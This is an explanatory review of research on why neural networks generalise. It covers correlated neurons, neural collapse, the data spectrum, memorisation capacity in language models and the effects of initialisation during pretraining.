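One of the experiments avoids the problem of poor fit. A network had to name two MNIST digits placed side by side, using a shared layer of 500 neurons. In the training images, a left digit below 5 always came with a right digit of 5 or more. The test images had no such link. DeCov cut the test error from 2.1% to 1.3% for the left digit and from 3.3% to 2.0% for the right one, while training accuracy stayed above 99.9%.

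Cogswell and colleagues argue that DeCov corrected for the false link between the digits. Many neurons can share an error of this kind, and averaging over noisy copies doesn't remove shared errors. But the penalty removed a little under 40% of the errors for each digit, even though the link was more informative about the right digit than the left, so some of the benefit probably had another source.

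DeCov penalises all covariance between neurons, whether it comes from shared signal or shared error. It would heavily penalise two noisy copies of the same signal, even if their errors were uncorrelated and averaging them would help. Doimo and colleagues argue that clones help by averaging out independent noise. DeCov's success is compatible with their account if the harmful part of the covariance was shared error.

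### Dropout and co-adaptation

Nitish Srivastava and colleagues introduced dropout to stop neurons from co-adapting, or relying on one another to fit the training data. Cogswell and colleagues measured lower covariance between activations when they trained with dropout, both on CIFAR-100 and in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Yet Zhang and Xu found that dropout makes neurons' input weights condense in a few directions, which should make the neurons more alike.

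Both can happen, because co-adapted neurons and copies are different. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and together they must contribute 1 to the output. They could contribute 10 and −9, as a co-adapted pair, or ½ each, as copies. If dropout removes each neuron half the time and doubles its activation otherwise, the co-adapted pair adds 10² + 9² = 181 to the variance of the output, and the copies add 0.5. Dropout therefore strongly favours the copies, although the activations are perfectly correlated in both cases. This doesn't explain why the covariance fell in the experiments by Cogswell and colleagues, but smaller activations would be enough to lower it.

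Better accuracy with dropout is also weak evidence for decorrelation because dropout does several things at once. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) separated two effects in controlled experiments: dropout changes the average loss that training minimises, and it adds randomness to each update, much as small batches do in SGD. The paper derived a formula for each effect from the derivatives of the model and the loss, and these formulas could replace dropout in practice. Zhang and Xu found that dropout also leads to flatter minima.

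### Similar weights and the generalisation gap

In *How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks?*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2020) compare neurons by their weights instead of their activations. They define a layer's weight correlation as the average absolute cosine similarity between its neurons' input weights. For convolutional filters, they compute the similarity for each input channel and average the results.

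Among nine architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the network with the higher weight correlation had the larger gap between test loss and training loss in 24 of the 36 possible pairs. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings, is therefore (24 − 12)/36 = 0.33. A random ranking of nine networks would do at least this well about one time in eight. A measure of how far the weights had moved during training also scored 0.33, and combining the two measures raised the score to 0.61.

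The measure is not very sensitive to duplicate neurons. VGG networks use 3 × 3 filters, so the measure compares nine weights at a time, and two random lists of nine numbers have an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.273. The three VGG networks in the study scored between 0.273 and 0.275. By this measure, their trained filters were no more alike than random ones, yet Chen and colleagues found large clusters of nearly identical neurons in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. An average over all pairs can easily miss such clusters. If 512 random filters became 64 groups of eight exact copies, the layer's effective width would fall from 512 to 64, but its weight correlation would rise only from 0.273 to 0.283.

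Jin and colleagues also intervened by penalising weight correlation during training. They compared networks at similar training loss, which avoids the main problem with DeCov. On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty lowered test error by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points in four networks. On MNIST, one network's error fell from 4.1% to 3.5% and another's rose from 1.4% to 1.6%. Since each figure has an uncertainty of 0.5 points, most of these changes could be noise. To save computation, they cut the VGG networks to four or eight channels per layer. In a layer that narrow, each channel may need to do a different job, so the result may not apply to layers with hundreds of surplus neurons.

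Making neurons' weights less similar does not necessarily make their activations less correlated. Suppose one neuron copies the brightness of a pixel and another copies that of its neighbour. Their weight vectors are at right angles, but if the brightnesses of neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.9, so do the neurons' activations.

### Enough dimensions for the task

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) compared 52 image classifiers trained on ImageNet and found that those with higher-dimensional activations tended to be more accurate. If using few dimensions helped networks generalise, we would expect the opposite. Effective dimension, measured by the participation ratio of the final layer's activations, had a correlation with accuracy of 0.75 on CIFAR-10 images and 0.67 on ImageNet images after controlling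 for the number of parameters.

This evidence is correlational, and the classifiers differed in many ways besides dimension. A wider final layer also tends to score higher because it gives a larger sample of neurons, as Chun and colleagues' formula shows. Controlling for the total number of parameters doesn't remove that effect.

The relationship reversed for language. Yadav trained eight text-processing networks to tell positive from negative sentences, and effective dimension correlated with accuracy at −0.96. For four networks on a three-class task, the correlation was −0.94.

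The number of classes might explain the reversal. If each class is a point equally distant from the others, ten classes span nine dimensions, three span two, and two span one. On the two-class task, the best network had an effective dimension of 1.3 and the worst had 4.4. On the three-class task, the best had 1.9 and the worst had 5.2. By contrast, the 11 image classifiers that Yadav trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, had effective dimensions of 1.9 to 4.2, all well below nine, and the more accurate classifiers tended to have higher effective dimensions. Networks may do best when they use about as many dimensions as the classes require. Testing this would take a series of tasks that differ only in the number of classes.

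One of Yadav's interventions fits this reading. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, keeping only the nine largest principal components of the 512 final activations lowered accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, so the other 503 dimensions were surplus for this task. Keeping only eight lowered accuracy by 3 points.

Yadav also added noise to the final activations. In the ResNet18, this raised the effective dimension from 9.8 to about 229 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Yadav concludes that dimension has a causal effect on accuracy. But noise also destroys information, so it would lower accuracy whatever it did to the dimension. Both interventions changed networks after training, so they can't show why training produced a function that generalises.

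A network can lose dimensions it doesn't need during training and still keep those it does. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the effective rank of activations fell sharply after a short initial phase, and fell further in larger networks, by a factor of up to 300. This correlation supports the correlated-neuron explanation but doesn't show that correlated neurons cause good generalisation. The measure multiplies the activations by the size of the later weights, so smaller weights could explain part of the fall.

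Dimensions that a network doesn't need for predicting class labels may still be useful. Becker and colleagues penalised features that tell individual images apart, and the penalty lowered test accuracy when they used a more powerful extra layer to detect those features.

### Neural collapse with random labels

A property that also appears in networks trained on random labels can't by itself explain generalisation. Correlation in the final layer is such a property because of neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Late in training, the final-layer activations for all the training images in a class gather at one point, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart. In a two-class problem, each neuron then takes at most two values over the training set, so any two neurons that vary have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, however wide the layer is.

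Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, gave every CIFAR-10 image a random label and trained fully connected networks and ResNet18s of several widths. Networks wide enough to memorise the labels also showed neural collapse, and wider ones showed more of it. Memorising networks can therefore have final layers as low-dimensional as those of networks that generalise. Mixon and colleagues had observed collapse with random labels earlier, according to *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

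Zhu and colleagues' theory explains why the labels make no difference, because its calculation does not include the images. They treated the final activations as numbers that training can set freely, on the grounds that a large enough network can produce any activations. They proved that, with a standard classification loss, weight decay and more neurons than classes, the loss is lowest only when the activations have collapsed. They also proved that the loss has no other local minima where training could get stuck.

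Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet18s on the true labels with SGD, Adam and L-BFGS, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. Collapse occurred in all the networks, but some had notably higher test accuracy than others.

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) also examined new images. The activations of training images collapsed in many of their networks, but those of test images never did. Networks trained on more CIFAR-10 images made fewer test errors, yet their training activations were less collapsed when training stopped. Collapse can also discard useful information. When they trained networks to separate images into two broad groups and then retrained them on the finer classes, the networks that had collapsed more did worse on the finer task.

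Collapse may still help a network generalise. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, point out that if the earlier layers generalise, collapse helps the final classifier to generalise too. This leaves open why the earlier layers generalise. Hui and colleagues found that in a network with three hidden layers, the last layer collapsed earliest and most, and the first layer collapsed least.

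The evidence from inner layers is more favourable to the correlated-neuron explanation. In the 2026 paper on the loss landscape and feature learning, the inner layers' rank was much lower with true labels than with random ones, so the explanation passes the random-label test there. The final layer's dimension depends largely on the number of classes, so correlation in that layer is a poor test of the explanation.

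### What memorising networks have in common

Collapse describes only the training images. In the October 2026 study by Attri and Guth, the 20 networks that had memorised the same random labels agreed on those images but not on new ones, whereas networks trained on true labels agreed on both. They measured disagreement on an image by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

H(p̄) − average of H(p_m),

where p_m is the list of class probabilities from network m, p̄ is the average of these lists, and H is entropy. If all 20 networks are certain but two choose each of the ten classes, every H(p_m) is zero and the divergence reaches its maximum, log 10.

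When networks were trained on random labels from different random starts, their predictions for a new image were spread evenly over all ten classes, so averaging many of them would favour no class. Predictions differed even more among networks that memorised labels for random pixels.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) made a similar comparison inside the network in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. They trained five networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels and five on one fixed set of random labels. Their method finds a weighted sum of one network's neurons and a weighted sum of another's that correlate as strongly as possible, then looks for further such pairs, so it can detect shared information even when no individual neurons match.

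In early layers, all the networks were about equally similar. In later layers, networks trained on true labels were much more similar to one another, while memorising networks were as different from one another as from the networks that generalised. Among networks trained on true labels, wider ones were more similar to one another and more accurate. The correlation between test accuracy and the distance between networks was −0.96, but width could have caused both the higher accuracy and the smaller distance.

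These studies show that networks trained on true labels learn similar functions, which any of the explanations for generalisation could accommodate. They don't show that neurons within one network are correlated. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) provides evidence about neurons within a network. In a set of 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that generalised best lost less accuracy when the experimenters deleted neurons than the five that generalised worst. This would be expected if good networks spread information over many neurons, but the evidence is again correlational, because the experimenters changed neurons after training and didn't change how the networks learned.

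### Low dimension from the data itself

The data could make neurons correlated and also make the task easy to generalise on. Natural images vary mostly along a few directions, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so neurons that take them as input are likely to be correlated even before training.

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, argue that training uses so few dimensions because of the data. A model is "sloppy" if a few combinations of its parameters matter a lot and the rest matter less and less. They tracked the predictions of many CIFAR-10 networks, with 0.6 million to 50 million weights, throughout training. Fifty dimensions preserved 98% of the differences between these predictions. Linear networks followed similar paths even though they have no nonlinear neurons that could condense, but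 they couldn't fit the data perfectly.

Mao and colleagues worked out why this happens in linear regression. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of the inputs' correlation matrix, and suppose they shrink geometrically, λᵢ = e^(−(i−1)c). With step size α, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along direction i by 1 − αλᵢ. If c = 1 and α = 0.5, then after 100 steps 8% of the error remains along the fourth direction, 40% along the fifth and 99% along the tenth. Training for 10,000 steps instead fits only four or five more directions. Small starting weights also keep the number of dimensions low, because the training paths then depend mainly on the targets rather than on where each network started.

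The data's spectrum alone fails the random-label test, because replacing the labels doesn't change the images. In the theory, however, the target is a linear function of the inputs, so it usually varies most along the directions where the inputs vary most. Random labels don't tend to do this, and fitting them also requires the directions where the inputs vary little. The rival explanation therefore needs both a steep spectrum and labels that align with its largest directions, as in the theorem by Oymak and colleagues. On this account, a network could generalise because of that alignment, and its correlated neurons would be a by-product.

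The theory covers linear models and describes predictions during training, not neurons in a layer, so it can't explain why several neurons become nearly identical when the task needs only one. But it does mean that correlated activations in a network trained on photographs aren't enough to show that training made the neurons merge.

### Changing the correlation and nothing else

Splitting every neuron in a trained layer into two exact copies adds many perfectly correlated pairs but doesn't change the test error, because the network still computes the same function. So if merging neurons improves generalisation, it must do so by changing which function the network learns, and an experiment to test this has to intervene during training.

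Clones did not form without weight decay in the experiments by Doimo and colleagues, but weight decay also shrinks the weights, so changing it can't isolate the effect of the clones. Forcing a layer to have low rank can also mislead. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) limited the rank of a weight matrix by writing it as a product of two smaller ones. Its control used the same factorisation without limiting the rank, and this alone made networks generalise seven to eight times sooner on three tasks. Without the control, the speed-up could have been attributed to the limit on rank. In the factorised network, the effective rank was highest when generalisation began and fell only afterwards, so low rank can't have triggered the improvement.

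A better experiment would train wide networks with the amount of weight decay that normally produces clones, and add a penalty only on pairs of neurons whose activations have a correlation above, say, 0.95. This would keep neurons from becoming near-copies without removing all their shared signal. The penalty would use correlation instead of covariance, because a network can lower covariance just by shrinking its activations. Control networks would have an equally strong penalty on the correlation between randomly chosen pairs. All the networks would have to fit every training label and have weights of similar total size. A matching experiment would leave out weight decay and make similar neurons more alike, again with random pairs as the control.

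If merging causes good generalisation, test error should rise more than in the control groups when the penalty keeps neurons apart, and fall more than in the control groups when training pulls them together. If the number of distinct neurons changes a lot but test error matches the controls, merging only accompanies generalisation. Repeating the runs on images transformed to vary equally in every direction would show whether the result depends on the data's spectrum.

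## Do the explanations hold for large language models?

A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, and it usually has far more training tokens than parameters. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) puts the ratio for contemporary models at 100 or more tokens per parameter. It gives the example of Llama 3, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. The open model OLMo-2 7B trained on about 4 trillion tokens, or roughly 570 per parameter, according to *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025). By contrast, the small Inception network that memorised CIFAR-10 had 33 parameters for every training image.

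If each token counts as a training example, large language models are not overparameterised. They also train on most of their text only a few times, and their training loss stays well above zero. On the first pass, a model predicts each batch before learning from it, so its loss on that batch measures how well it predicts new text, apart from any duplicates. The main questions for language models are why larger ones predict new text better and what they use their parameters for, rather than the original puzzle of how a network can fit every example and still predict new ones.

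The original puzzle returns when someone fine-tunes a language model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Ten thousand examples of 500 tokens each contain 5 million tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model has 1,600 parameters per token.

### Which arguments need an exact fit

Several of the earlier arguments apply only to networks that fit their training data exactly, or almost exactly:

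| Argument | Needs an exact or near-exact fit? |
|---|---|
| Most parameter settings that fit the data generalise well | Yes |
| Gradient descent finds the smallest exact fit or the widest margin | Yes |
| Test error falls again past the interpolation threshold | Yes |
| Averaging over clones reduces noise | Probably, since clones did not form in ImageNet networks that fell short of an exact fit |
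| Small starting weights make neurons align early in training | No |
| Weight decay limits the number of neuron directions | No |
| Networks learn simple patterns first | No |
| Networks that compress well have a guaranteed error | No |

Arguments that require a network to fit its training data exactly might have counterparts for language models. For example, most parameter settings with a given training loss might predict new text equally well, but the existing theorems don't establish whether they do.

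Double descent explains little about ordinary pretraining. A language model's effective model complexity, the number of examples it can fit almost perfectly, is far below the number of tokens it trains on. In that region, the hypothesis by Nakkiran and colleagues and the classical theory both predict that larger models do better.

### Separating memorisation from generalisation

A model that correctly completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" may have memorised the answer or calculated it. Morris and colleagues separate the two by measuring compression. If a model gives a text probability p, a standard coding method can store the text in about −log₂ p bits, so a text with probability 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

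memorised bits = max(0, log₂ p_model − log₂ p_reference).

If the reference model needs 60 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 40, the trained model has memorised 20 bits. If both need 40, the measure counts all of the compression as generalisation. For real text, the reference model is trained on a larger collection that includes the same passages. The measure can therefore understate memorisation, because it counts anything both models have memorised as generalisation.

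Random text avoids this problem because it contains no patterns to learn. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence holds 704 bits. As they added sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, or about 35,700 sequences' worth. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

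At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model could store about 29 billion bits. If each of Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens contained just one bit that general knowledge couldn't predict, the total would be about 520 times that capacity. The 3.6-bit figure comes from models 400 times smaller, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds for the model to store all of that information. By contrast, random labels for all of CIFAR-10 contain only 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits for each of Inception's parameters.

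### When the data exceed the capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with deduplicated web text. As the training set grew, memorisation increased until it reached the models' capacity. It then fell, and the models began to predict new text better. Test loss peaked when the information in the training set was about equal to the capacity. This is double descent with the amount of data changing instead of the number of parameters. The same effect occurs in linear regression.

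When trained on enough text, the models could complete passages from that text no more often than passages they had never seen. This holds for typical passages in text without duplicates. A model can still memorise a passage that appears many times.

Morris and colleagues suggest that a model generalises when it runs out of capacity to memorise, because it then has to share information between examples. But a lack of capacity can't be the only reason. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime number. Some of the smaller models generalised without delay even though they had enough capacity to memorise all the training answers.

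Song and Ye explain this by speed. They measured how long models took to memorise random answers, and found that it depended mainly on f, the share of the model's capacity that the answers would fill:

memorisation time ≈ 12.1 e^(11.1f) epochs.

A model trained by gradient descent doesn't necessarily memorise the answers, even when it has room to. Answers that fill 10% of a model's capacity take about 37 epochs to memorise, and answers that fill 50% take about 3,100. A small model may therefore learn the rule before it has time to memorise the answers. The same answers fill a smaller share of a large model's capacity, so it memorises them first and generalises later, which is called grokking. The model size at which memorising became faster than learning the rule was strongly related to the size at which grokking began, although the two sizes differed by a consistent amount.

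### Later estimates of capacity

The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter has held up in similar experiments but depends on what the model memorises and how it trains. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured 3.95 bits per parameter in a model with 2.2 million parameters after 256,000 training steps, up from 3.04 after 16,000. They also tested LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. On the same model, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter.

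In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise random facts of the form (subject, relation, object). The width it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which seems at first to contradict the idea that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The network that memorised 49,920 facts had just 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each entity and relation.

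However, the table grew with the number of entities and held 99% of all the parameters. Counting all of them, the larger models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues also varied the number of entities while keeping the number of facts at 9,216. With 9,216 entities, a width of 6 was enough. With 144 entities and 64 relations, the table was much smaller, so another part of the network needed more parameters and the width had to rise to about 46. By their formula for the parameter count, these two networks stored about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter, respectively.

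| Study | What the model memorised | Models | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | Up to 20 million parameters | About 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences | 2.2 million parameters | 3.95 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | Up to about 320,000 parameters | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers | Small two-layer transformers | 0.785 |

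All these measurements come from small models trained many times on the same data. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 passes. They cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact but only 1 bit after 100. Large language models are trained on most passages far fewer times, so they probably memorise less of them than their capacity would allow.

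The training objective also affects how much a model memorises. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter to add three-digit numbers, either by imitating correct answers or by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts. At equal accuracy, the adapter stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples when trained by imitation. The result illustrates the distinction Arpit and colleagues drew in 2017 between what a network could represent and what its training procedure leads it to learn.

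### Learning a rule and storing exceptions

Language models need to memorise some things. A model can use a rule to form "jumped" from "jump", but it has to memorise that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies how networks learn rules and memorise facts together, in a setting simple enough to solve mathematically.

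Each input is a list of d random Gaussian numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label is the sign of a fixed weighted sum of those numbers, which is the rule to be learned. Otherwise the label is a random +1 or −1, which represents a fact to be memorised. The training data don't mark which labels are random. To succeed, a model must apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the random labels it was trained on. The training data are the same as in a standard problem with noisy labels, but here a model that ignores the noise doesn't meet the second requirement.

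A linear model can't do both jobs well, because the weights that express the rule can't also reproduce labels unrelated to it. Farné and colleagues show that kernel regression can. This method predicts from a weighted sum of the similarities between an input and each training input, and it is equivalent to an infinitely wide network that trains only its output weights. In their setting, any of a broad family of similarity measures behaves like

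K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ★²ρ²,

where ρ is close to 1 when an input is compared with itself and close to 0 for two different random inputs. The first term lets the model learn the rule. The second nearly vanishes for different inputs, because squaring a small number makes it much smaller. It therefore gives each training example its own place to store a label, with almost no effect on new inputs.

The second term also acts on the rule like weight decay of strength μ★². With squared error and explicit weight decay λ, the model learns the rule best when

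λ + μ★² = μ₁²(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

The right-hand side is 0.94μ₁² if 10% of the labels are facts and 1.45μ₁² if 20% are. When μ★² alone equals this amount, the model needs no explicit weight decay to learn the rule as well as this method can, so it also recalls every fact. If μ★² is smaller, learning the rule best requires some explicit weight decay, which makes the model forget some facts. If μ★² is larger, the model recalls the facts but learns the rule less well.

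The surplus parameters are therefore useful because they store exceptions with little harm to the general rule. Benign overfitting works by the same mechanism, but here the memorised labels are worth keeping.

A model that stores facts this way still makes more errors on new inputs than an ideal learner. With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per input dimension, its best error was 20.8%, close to the ideal learner's 20.1%. But once there is enough data, quadrupling it only halves the error of kernel regression with squared loss, while the ideal learner's error falls to a quarter. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a network that learns its own features could match the ideal rate and still recall the facts.

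They did test such networks on images. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars. After training a four-layer convolutional network, they refitted its output weights with different amounts of weight decay. The version that did best on new cats and dogs also recalled every car's label. With random, untrained features, the best version for cats and dogs got many of the car labels wrong. This task may be easier than learning irregular verbs, because the picture shows whether the rule applies.

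Farné and colleagues tested no language models, and their main results assume many more parameters than examples. A language model has too few parameters to memorise every token as an exception. It could still have ample capacity for facts if rules account for most of its training text, but the theory doesn't establish how pretraining divides capacity between rules and facts.

### Starting weights and reasoning

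In transformers, smaller starting weights can favour learning rules over memorising answers. Xu, Zhang and Zhou describe an experiment in which a transformer was trained on 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of four simple arithmetic functions, then tested on the other two. With large starting weights, it only memorised the training examples. With smaller ones, it could apply the pairs it had trained on to new numbers, and with the smallest it also got the two new pairs right. The weight vectors of its neurons became more alike as the starting weights got smaller.

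Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found that weight decay also influences which solution a transformer learns. They suggest that a preference for low complexity leads the network to learn the rules, since four functions are simpler to store than every answer. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) found that, in a simplified model, the embeddings of numbers used in reasoning tasks quickly became ordered, with nearby numbers having more similar embeddings. Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, although *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024) reports similar results for GPT-2 on real datasets.

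Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested small starting weights in pretraining in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, with up to 3 billion parameters in total. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, the usual starting weights have a standard deviation of about 0.022, and the small ones about 0.0005. Small weights lowered the loss on held-out text by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 at 1.5 billion. Two changes to the architecture restored the advantage at the larger size. One reduced a constant in the normalisation layers that had hidden the effect of small weights, and the other prevented excessive attention to the first token.

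When the starting weights were small, the rows of the weight matrices gathered into a few groups early in training and later spread out again. This early condensation didn't happen with standard starting weights. Models with standard starting weights also predict new text well, so a language model doesn't need early condensation to generalise.

With the two architectural changes, small starting weights raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 2.7% to 7.6%. They also raised its score on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, from 8.8% to 13.0%, so the benchmark results don't show a simple shift from memorising to reasoning either. These gains can't be credited to condensation alone, because changing the starting weights affects much else in training.

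### When token embeddings align

Another kind of alignment appears to hurt small language models. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses "condensation" to mean that the activation vectors of different tokens in a text point in nearly the same direction. This differs from the condensation described earlier, in which different neurons become alike. For example, adding the same large vector to every token's activations would align the tokens without changing the correlation between any two neurons.

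This alignment was severe in small models such as GPT-2 and weaker in larger ones from the same families. In OLMo-3 7B, it was strongest at the start of pretraining and then declined. When Liu and colleagues added a pretraining penalty that spread the tokens out, a small model's average score on ten language tasks rose by 1.17 points. Like the DeCov experiments on images, this result shows that more similar activations aren't always better, but the experiment didn't test whether near-copies of neurons help.

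### Effective rank during pretraining

Li and colleagues measured how many directions the final layer uses as pretraining goes on. They computed the effective rank of its activation covariance, using the version that is more sensitive to small eigenvalues than the participation ratio is. In OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion, the rank went through three phases:

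1. **Collapse.** The rank fell quickly while the training schedule was still raising the step size, and the models produced repetitive text.
2. **Expansion.** The rank grew two- to threefold. In the Pythia models, predictions increasingly matched how often short phrases occurred in the training text.
3. **Compression.** The activations became concentrated in fewer directions, and most of the improvement on TriviaQA occurred.

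OLMo-2 7B later went through further expansion and compression. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a randomly initialised model trained on time series also went through a collapse followed by an expansion, so the pattern isn't specific to text.

Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both the second and third phases, which makes it hard to call the second memorisation and the third generalisation. Li and colleagues also describe their evidence as mainly correlational. In a small linear model, they reproduced the compression only when some classes were much more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes. Both conditions hold for language, where a few tokens are very common and the vocabulary is much larger than the layer's width. Compression can therefore arise without an exact fit and without nonlinear neurons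 merging.

Even when a model's activations are compressed, its accuracy can depend on many directions. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten largest directions in OLMo-2 7B's activations, its accuracy on SciQ fell from 97.0% to 15.5%. Removing those ten and keeping the rest left it at 96.6%. In the ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, by contrast, nine of 512 directions were enough. A language model has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens instead of ten classes, so it can use more dimensions. These measurements don't show how many near-copies of neurons a large language model contains, because effective rank doesn't count distinct neurons.
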